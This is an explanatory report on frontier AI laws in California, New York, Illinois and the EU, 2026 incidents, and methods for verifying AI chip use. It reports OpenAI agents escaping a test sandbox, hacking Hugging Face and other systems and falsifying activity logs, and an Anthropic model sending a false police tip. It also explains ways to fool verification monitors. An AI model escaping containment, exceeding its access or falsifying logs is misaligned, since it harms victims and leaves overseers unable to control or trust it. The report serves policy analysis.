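A common authority solves several problems that rivals cannot solve on their own. If a company breaks a shared pledge, the others can retaliate only by dropping their own restraint, but a court can fine the offender and leave everyone else's restraint in place. A court can also punish a company that cares little about future cooperation, as long as the company can pay the fine. Finally, a law avoids the antitrust risk of a private pact.

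### What the four laws require

The three state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier developer is one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. If it also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a large frontier developer and has further duties. The EU has no revenue test. It presumes that a model trained using more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", which triggers its strictest duties.

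| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| **Published** | Safety framework, report on each new model | Same | Same | Summary of training data |
| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
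| **Outside audit** | None required | None required | Every year | None every year, but the European Commission can evaluate models |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Only the Californian and European duties are therefore in force in December 2026. A voluntary EU code of practice gives more specific deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

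The state laws make a company's safety framework enforceable. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the statute, shows that California's attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". But the developer writes that framework and can loosen it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI could lawfully keep and use its clause about rivals with weaker safeguards.

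None of the three state laws forbids a company to release a dangerous model. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a ban on releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version of the law dropped it. The EU comes closer to a deployment limit, because the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), defends California's lighter approach as a way to collect evidence for later rules while the technology changes quickly.

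The state laws also have a gap for smaller companies. A frontier developer with revenue under $500 million must still report serious incidents, but the main penalty clauses in California and New York cover only large developers.

### Internal deployment

All three states define "deploy" as making a model available to someone else, so a company can use a new model in-house without publishing a report on it. A large developer's framework must still explain how the developer decides whether to use a model extensively in-house and how it manages the risk that the model will get around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

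These summaries might help a state office notice a problem, but they are confidential, so they cannot reassure a rival that wants to know what the company is doing. The laws also do not limit how many copies of a model may work on AI research or what those copies may do.

The EU's AI Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the European market, and it excludes research and testing before then. One of its recitals, which guide how courts read the law, also excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers a model that helps write its own commercial successor.

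### Who checks the company's account

The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told a hearing in August 2026 that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, gives auditors access to unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings.

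The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, which can distort the results. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with auditors who measured pollution at industrial plants in Gujarat, India. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. Illinois could copy this design, though few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer and many of them have worked for one.

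### What a $1 million fine deters

For a company at the $500 million threshold, a first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 18 hours of sales. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005%, or less than half an hour of sales. A later fine of $3 million in New York or Illinois is at most 0.6% of annual revenue. The EU could fine the larger company up to $600 million.

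Suppose a developer would gain $5 million by skipping a test that its framework requires and releasing a model early. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. A $10 million fine would deter it if the chance of being caught were above 50%. California's bill originally had a maximum fine of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

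Fines can add up, because failing to report an incident and making a misleading statement about it are separate violations. New York and Illinois also require a form of registration. From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. In Illinois, the fine for not filing one is $1,000 a day, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). That is trivial for a large developer, so the requirement will matter mainly if a court is willing to order a company that hasn't filed to stop.

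Other sanctions could harm a company much more, but they all depend on someone finding out what it did. If an AI agent damages someone's systems, the owner can sue under ordinary law, though New York's act creates no new right to do so. A judge can order the company to change how it trains or tests its models. Customers may leave, and employees may quit or report what they know. California protects staff responsible for managing serious risks when they report a violation to the attorney general.

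### Who found out about the 2026 incidents

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission. The victims and the public often learned of the intrusions late.

| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | July | Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI later traced it to its own tests |
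| OpenAI agents hijacked a German website | May | A news report in September |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal | June | The government was told in September |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website | July | Anthropic detected and reported it about two months later |

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked it to its own models. OpenAI identified its models as the source on 21 July, although it had noticed irregular activity as early as May. It let outside researchers investigate only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

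The Australian prime minister called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable", though its direct effects were minor, according to the trade publication *Information Age*. The Philadelphia police called the delay in their case "unacceptable", *Fortune* reported.

A shorter legal deadline would not necessarily have helped, because California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. A company that discovers in late August what its agent did in June can report it in early September and still comply. New York's 72-hour deadline also starts only once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Such deadlines give companies an incentive to monitor less closely, unless the law also requires good monitoring.

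California's Office of Emergency Services concluded that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. An incident generally counts only if it kills or injures someone, or causes a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to cases of actual harm before passing the bill.

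The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes only tests "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, and some also falsified parts of their activity logs. California could therefore argue that the incident was reportable, although it would still have to show the higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so if the state's reading is right, their 72-hour deadlines would not have applied to the attack either.

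OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Lehane wrote in September that developers should have to notify an organisation promptly in writing if a model gets past the organisation's security during development or testing and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected data. Such a rule would help victims like Hugging Face more than a report to a state emergency office. Australia would have gained little from SB 53 even if the Medicare breach had been reportable, because the law does not require California to pass reports on to foreign governments.

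### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He relied on older, more general laws, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. He accuses OpenAI of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

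According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. Many of the incidents may have been minor. Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, and no competitor could have compelled it to answer such questions.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total would depend on how the court counts violations. Counting 80 incidents once each would bring it to only $400,000. In 2022, however, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations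 and change its practices, which could matter more than the fines.

### When the system breaks the limit

OpenAI had told its agents to hack, but only inside an isolated test environment. KQED reports that they found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected them to the outside, reached the internet, and looked for the answers to their test at Hugging Face. A developer can therefore break a deployment limit that it meant to keep. Older weapons are not a close match because they cannot find their way around a barrier, though wind can blow gas back over the army that released it and a mine can kill the wrong person.

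A soldier who disobeys orders is a better comparison, though it again raises Morrow's problem of noise, because outsiders cannot easily tell an accident from a deliberate breach. The law of war partly addresses this through command responsibility, which holds commanders responsible for their troops' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. California makes a similar argument when it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's defence that every major lab has this problem may even help the state, since a widely known problem is easier to foresee.

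The comparison with an army is inexact in several ways. An army can deter soldiers by threatening to punish them, but a developer has to retrain its model or restrict what the model can access. Copies of a model also share the same tendencies, unlike soldiers, who differ from one another. Of about 1,200 OpenAI agents that found an unauthorised message board, around 700 joined the attack. But a developer has far more control than a commander, because it decides how to train the system and what to connect it to, and can afterwards read the logs and rerun the same situation.

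Penalties can still reduce accidents by making prevention worth the money. Suppose $2 million spent on better isolation would cut the yearly chance of a breach from 20% to 5%. This spending saves the developer money only if a breach would cost it more than about $13 million ($2 million ÷ 0.15). A $1 million fine is far less than that, so most of the incentive has to come from lawsuits and lost business.

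Heavy penalties for accidents can also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because the more they find, the more they can be punished for. American aviation regulators deal with this by waiving penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. An AI law could similarly punish concealment much more severely than the incident itself.

Accidental breaches are also a strong reason to prefer a court to retaliation between rivals. Suppose each of two developers has a 5% chance per round of accidentally breaching the limit, and the other would see the breach and respond by abandoning the limit for good. The chance that both avoid a breach in any round is 0.95², or about 90%, so the arrangement would last only about ten rounds on average, even if both intended to comply. A court can penalise the breach, order repairs and keep the limit in force.

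### Developers the law does not reach

State laws can lose their force even within their own states. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against "onerous and excessive" state AI laws, and KPMG says it is unclear whether these three laws will face a challenge. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. California therefore could not use it to restore limits that the Pentagon had negotiated out of such a contract.

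A state legislature has even less power over a foreign rival. A laboratory in Beijing that serves only Chinese customers does not have to follow California's AI rules, and no American court can fine the Chinese army. If those rules seriously slowed American developers, such a rival would benefit. The rules now mostly require paperwork, so the benefit is probably small, but a real limit on deployment would increase it.

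The counter-argument is that a law reaches anyone who wants to sell in the market it covers. California's SB 53 also applies to companies based outside the state. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, and the EU's rules apply to any company that puts a model on the European market. Developers also prefer not to build a different product for every jurisdiction. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the California, New York and Illinois laws already amount to a national standard in practice. OpenAI's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) urges other states to pass matching laws.

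Italy has tested the argument on two chatbots. In March 2023 its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, then added privacy controls and an age check and restored the service within about a month. In January 2025 the same regulator questioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered a block, but anyone could still download DeepSeek's model weights and run them. The threat of losing market access puts strong pressure on a company that earns billions from customers in California or Europe, but little on a developer that gives its models away and none on a government that builds them for its own use.

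## Checking what AI chips are used for

No court can order a foreign government to hand over its records, as a Californian court can order OpenAI to, so two states that agreed to limit AI would have to check each other's data centres themselves. Most proposals for doing this focus on chips, because algorithms and data take up almost no space and are easy to hide, whereas a state that wants to run a large model for millions of users needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

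### Declared and undeclared work

Baker and colleagues assume that each state would declare how many AI chips it has and what they are doing. The party that checks the declaration, the verifier, then has to establish four things:

1. The declared work took place as described.
2. The declared work follows the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no hidden data centres.

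Suppose a treaty allows states to run only models that outside testers have approved. A state could cheat in four ways: it could run an unapproved model and record it as an approved one, declare the unapproved model and hope nobody notices the missing approval, leave some of the computing at a known site out of its declaration, or move that computing to a secret site. It needs only one of these ways and would choose the one with the weakest check.

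### Six sources of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three that are technical and three that depend on people. Each layer could in principle cover all four points.

The most direct evidence would come from security features inside the chips. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software. The approved software could then sign a certificate for every job, stating which model produced which outputs from which inputs. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties feed encrypted data into a program they both agreed on, without either seeing the other's data. A verifier could use it to test a model that it isn't allowed to copy.

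Chip makers already sell versions of both features, but skilled attackers have often broken them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module that had passed a demanding certification. A verifier may also distrust the company that designed the chip. China, for example, would have to consider whether an American designer had left a secret way around the safeguards. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip. Replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

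*Beyond Training* (2026) is more optimistic about using these features for the narrower task of proving to an outsider that a specific model produced a specific output. It rates this as feasible in the near term, because cloud companies already have the equipment and could adapt it within two or three years. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents such a service.

Network taps copy data as it passes between machines, without relying on the chip. Analysts can compare the copies with what the declared work should have produced. Operators could add taps to existing data centres, but the taps could keep only random samples, because a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared work. Taps on the links between individual chips would reveal more, but manufacturers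 would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware to make room for them.

Analog sensors record physical quantities such as power use and temperature. They are simpler than taps and reveal much less about a company's secrets, but also less about what the chips are doing, because a chip's useful work ranges from under 1% to around 90% of its theoretical maximum, depending on the job. A verifier therefore has to combine the readings with other evidence, and researchers have only recently begun to test how well this works.

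The people who build and run AI systems could also report a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and a data centre also needs builders, guards and suppliers. A government might watch its employees closely enough to stop them from contacting anyone. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees should regularly visit an office that the verifier controls, and that every visit should last the same time so that informants do not stand out. This programme could start sooner than the technical layers. It would work badly against a small, loyal team whose members each know only part of the project. AI systems that take over engineering work will also reduce the number of people who know anything.

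Interviews can catch employees who do not intend to report anything, because people lying about the same project may contradict one another. Interviews are easy to set up, but their value depends on how well the employees lie. Better lie detectors would help, but governments could abuse them, so Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them.

National intelligence agencies can use spies, intercepted messages and hacking without the other state's cooperation, so theirs is the only layer of verification that works well against a state that has made no agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But other countries may find secret evidence hard to check, and an agency that publishes it may expose its sources.

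None of the technical layers is ready to stop a determined state, and Baker and colleagues expect that to remain true until researchers make substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion but points out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras now if governments let them in.

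### One day's check at a data centre

Suppose a site with 10,000 chips may run only approved models. A daily check could combine several of these methods:

1. For each request, the operator stores the input, the output, the version of the model and the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. It sends the verifier only a digital fingerprint of each record.
2. The verifier picks 3,200 fingerprints at random, and the operator has to produce the matching records. If it has altered any of them, their fingerprints no longer match.
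3. A trusted cluster re-runs those requests. This is a small group of chips that the verifier supplies and secures, in a room where the operator controls what information leaves.
4. The cluster checks that the results agree and that the model is on the approved list. It reports only whether the site passed.
5. The verifier reads power sensors to find out how long the site's chips were active, and compares this with the time the declared work should have taken.

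The sample can be small because the chance of catching false records does not depend on how many requests the site handled. If the operator falsified a fraction p of its records, the chance that k random records include at least one false one is 1 − (1−p)ᵏ. With p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, that is about 96%. If the operator falsified only one record in 10,000, a daily sample of the same size would catch a false record 27% of the time, but the chance of catching at least one over ten days would be about 96%.

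Re-running records cannot reveal requests that the operator never recorded, which is why the verifier needs the power readings. The calculation is

chip-hours explained = declared tokens ÷ tokens per chip-hour.

Suppose the site declared 1.44 trillion tokens, and the verifier estimates that an efficient chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, or 7.2 million an hour. The declared work should then take 200,000 chip-hours. If the sensors show that the chips were active for 230,000 chip-hours, then 30,000 are unaccounted for, equal to 1,250 chips running for a day.

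The operator may have used those chips for something forbidden, or it may just have been less efficient than the verifier assumed. At about 1,740 tokens a second, the declared work would account for all the chip use. A verifier that assumes lower efficiency will raise fewer false alarms but leave more room for cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation, so that the verifier can safely assume a high figure.

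An operator can also overstate how much work it did, for instance by running a request once and listing it many times. The verifier can check for duplicates. A subtler trick is to declare long outputs that the operator could predict without running the whole model. The verifier could counter this by demanding some of the model's intermediate calculations, which are harder to fake.

### Why two honest runs can differ

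The check assumes that the trusted cluster will get the same answer as the original chips, but it often will not. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds down to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A busy chip processes many users' requests together and may add the same numbers in a different order at different times.

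These differences are tiny, but a language model generates one token at a time. If two candidates are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one is selected, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt through one model produced 80 different answers, even with random sampling turned off. A verifier that demanded identical answers would therefore accuse honest operators, but accepting any plausible answer would let an operator substitute a cheaper model.

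The proposed solution uses the random seed. A model scores each possible next token, adds a random number to each score, and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier that knows the seed can recreate the random numbers and work out which token the model should have picked. It feeds the operator's actual answer into the model, so one changed token does not invalidate all the later comparisons.

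Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.02 for "cat", 5.01 for "dog" and 2.30 for "tax". If the operator reported "dog", its total is only 0.01 below the highest, a gap that rounding could easily explain. The gap for "tax" would be 2.72, which rounding almost certainly could not explain. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens before deciding whether the operator ran the model it declared.

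In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could distinguish a model from a compressed version of itself almost perfectly after 300 tokens, and an entirely different model should be easier to detect. The method was less reliable when the researchers accepted several types of hardware. For one model, it then could not reliably detect a small change in how random the output was. This problem disappeared when the researchers used the same hardware and software as the operator.

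Operators could also remove most of the differences by converting a model's weights to whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order, and by re-running whole batches of requests together. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) note in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that DeepSeek has released software that produces repeatable results, apparently with little loss of speed. Engineers therefore seem able to solve the problem of numerical differences if a treaty gives them a reason to.

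For now, an operator can hide information in the small differences that a verifier tolerates. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies the same kind of check to theft, because a thief could smuggle out a model's weights in ordinary-looking answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still get through. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

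### Looking for work nobody declared

In the daily check, the operator made its own fingerprints and could have left some requests out. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway at the point where a data centre connects to the outside world. It would fingerprint everything that enters or leaves and send the fingerprints to the verifier. Optical splitters would divide the light in the fibre to give each side its own copy of the signal. The operator could then confirm the verifier was getting only fingerprints, and neither side would have to trust a processor the other had built.

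Nobody has built the gateway yet, though its designers expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. The gateway would make it much harder to send the results of secret work out of the building, but it would not prevent the work itself. That is a serious weakness for a cap on automated AI research, because AI agents could spend months improving the next model before any results had to leave the building.

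Power sensors might expose such work while it is happening. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip was doing what was permitted, which was reading prompts, generating answers or sitting idle. He built a detector from those recordings alone, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. When he hid training among the permitted work in five ways, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training. In a continuous test, it found all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds.

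It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was generating answers for only about half an hour of that time and was otherwise idle. The data therefore cannot rule out several false alarms an hour on a busy chip. At a site with 10,000 chips, even one false alarm per chip per day would give inspectors 10,000 alarms to investigate each day.

Kimpson's detector avoids a weakness of two other detectors from 2026, which had learned from examples of training. Their detection rates fell as low as 43% and 48% when operators disguised training in a way the detectors had not encountered. But Kimpson did not test his detector against the disguise that had worked best against those two, and he used a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

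The recordings of permitted work are the easiest part to attack. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording, the detector may learn to treat training as normal. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of recordings was enough to hide the most difficult case completely, and no alarm revealed the tampering. Kimpson compares this to a problem in checking nuclear warheads. Inspectors can compare a weapon with a template, but they must first know that the template is a real warhead.

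The experiment also separates only training from inference. A deployment limit usually allows some inference and forbids the rest, so the most important distinction is between permitted and forbidden inference. A model would probably draw similar amounts of current whether it was answering customers' questions or planning a cyberattack.

### Finding hidden data centres

Sensors and gateways can only help at sites the verifier knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be before it becomes hard to find. It measures size in H100-equivalents, each being the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

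| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Data centres that nobody tries to conceal are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but detection drops sharply below that. In one analysis of satellite images, software recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records would not reliably reveal these smaller sites, because even a 10 MW site uses about as much power as some factories and cryptocurrency mines, and an operator can avoid the records altogether by generating its own electricity.

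Another approach is to count the chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had produced 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and it traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

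A million chips could fill 100 hidden sites of 10,000 each, if each chip matched an H100. That is a rough upper limit and does not mean that anyone has hidden them. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located the buildings housing only 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large, visible ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their main figure, the threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, rests on a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and concealment could make larger ones harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They did not study concealment in depth or consider legal and commercial obstacles.

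Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres, partly because several small sites can work together as one large one. New chips are the easiest to track, because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Under a treaty, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered site. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track, because inspectors would have to find them first.

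### Why deployment is harder to police than training

Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, usually for months, which gives a verifier many chances to detect it. Deployment can use far fewer chips for much less time. At 2,000 tokens per chip per second, a site with 1,000 chips could run 20,000 AI agents that each produced 100 tokens a second. At that rate, the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that found an unauthorised message board in July would have needed about 60 chips. Large models may run several times more slowly, but even a site with 600 chips would be far too small for outsiders to find reliably.

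Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for activities that use thousands of chips over several months. They acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous at a smaller scale, where they think only the chip features and network taps might work. A small deployment's power use could fall within the sensors' margin of error, and the deployment might need too few people for whistleblowers to be a serious threat. The 1,250 chips left unexplained in the daily check could have run 25,000 agents.

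Some methods of policing training do not restrict deployment. Scher and Thiergart are especially hopeful about limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data with the outside. A group of 128 chips might have fast connections inside it but only a slow one to everything else. The limit would block large training runs, which need many groups to exchange huge amounts of data. Inference could continue almost as before, because answering users' questions in text requires sending very little data.

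A developer also trains a model once but can copy it any number of times. A one-terabyte model fits on a drive that cost less than $100 in 2024. To monitor every deployment, a verifier would have to know where all the copies are. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a closely watched data centre. That might work for a model that has never left the building, but it cannot work for one that anyone can download or that a spy has already stolen.

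Even perfect records would not always show what a chip was being used for. A log might prove that an approved model corrected 500 lines of code, but not whether the code was for a customer or for the developer's next AI system. A second AI system inside the trusted cluster could read the requests and judge their purpose, but an operator could then split a forbidden project into small tasks that each looked harmless.

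Reading the requests sent to a model would also mean storing them, and they may contain medical records or state secrets. Some AI companies promise certain customers that they will store nothing. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would cost only around 0.01% as much as running the model. They suggest deleting records after a few days, or letting large customers store their own records and hand them over when asked.

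Limits on the amount of computing look easier to check than limits on its purpose. If a treaty capped the computing capacity a developer could use for automated AI research, the developer could run its research in one building and serve customers from another. Inspectors would count the chips in the research building. In the customer building, they would check that the work matched requests from outside, which a gateway could record. The developer might still disguise research as customer requests, but it would have to disguise a lot of it to gain much.

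### What inspections give away

States may refuse inspections even when they want the limit. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains the reason. An agreement needs enough monitoring to convince each side that the other is complying, but the same monitoring can teach an enemy where a state's weapons are, how they work and how to defeat them. If one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow, they will not reach an agreement, even though both would be better off with one.

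After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, had to convince the world that he had given up his banned weapons, but he also feared what inspectors might learn about his forces and personal security. His fear was reasonable, because American officials said in 1999 that US spies had worked under cover of the United Nations inspection teams.

The New START treaty shows how two rivals can avoid this problem. From 2011 it limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. The two sides exchanged lists of their weapons, with an identifying number for each missile, and each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, but the hosts covered the warheads to hide their design.

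These inspections revealed numbers and locations without making either side much more vulnerable, because missile silos were already visible to satellites, and submarines at sea remained hidden and could retaliate after an attack. The system still depended on both governments' consent. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

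A registry could list each AI chip and its location, and inspectors could check a random sample. Governments might worry that the list would help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Checking what the chips do is much more sensitive. An inspector who copies a model's weights has the model, a risk that doesn't arise when inspectors count warheads. Training methods, users' requests, and a weapon's targeting software may also be secret. Coe and Vaynman expect states to protect secrets like targeting software even if that means losing an agreement.

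Confidential computing might ease this trade-off, because a verifier could test the model without seeing it. The result could be a single bit, "pass" or "fail", even if the weights take up a terabyte. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this in safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology. A trusted cluster could run such tests without relying on the operator's own chips.

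However, the two sides would then have to trust the equipment. A company in a voluntary test has little reason to attack the equipment, but a state hiding a military project might spend billions on doing so. The inspected state would also fear that a hidden flaw in the verifier's machines could leak the weights it had hoped to protect.

The trade-off also returns when a site fails the test. A single bit cannot show whether the operator broke the rules, made a mistake or had a faulty sensor, and an accused state will say the test was wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier should first ask for an explanation and then investigate the site more closely. If doubts remain, its staff could ask to read the operator's code directly, or demand that the site shut down while they investigate. An honest state would then have to reveal some of the secrets that confidential computing was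 supposed to protect, or refuse and look guilty.

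## A draft treaty, chip denial and the threat of sabotage

An inspection can at best show that a state has probably cheated. Other states then have to stop or punish the cheating. The most detailed plan for this in AI is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out its fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, modelling many of them on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. They accept that the political will to adopt the treaty does not yet exist.

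### What the draft would ban

Any state could join the treaty, but the United States and China would run it as the first members of an Executive Council. The Council would decide by consensus, so either country could block any decision. A technical body under the Council would keep registers of chips, coordinate inspections and adjust the thresholds. In an emergency it could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

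The main limits apply to training, measured in arithmetic operations.

| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, and approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model older than the treaty | Banned |

These numbers are low. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 3×10²⁴ operations, and California's law covers only developers that have used more than 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

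Within 120 days, each member would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into a registered and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Companies could keep their large data centres where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. The chip limit fits the training limits, because 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Finding every such cluster would be much harder than registering it, because Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold for reliable detection is 10,000 H100-equivalents, about 600 times higher.

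Counting operations would also become less useful over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer of them. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of about a threefold reduction each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips. Members would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, but a few people with ordinary computers could do some of this work unnoticed.

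### Running existing models

The draft places few limits on deployment. Companies could keep running their existing models, including versions of ChatGPT, on monitored chips. Inspectors would check that the chips were not training new models, and could slow the connections between chips to make large training runs impractical. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. People could also keep using models whose weights developers had already released, since nobody could recall all the copies.

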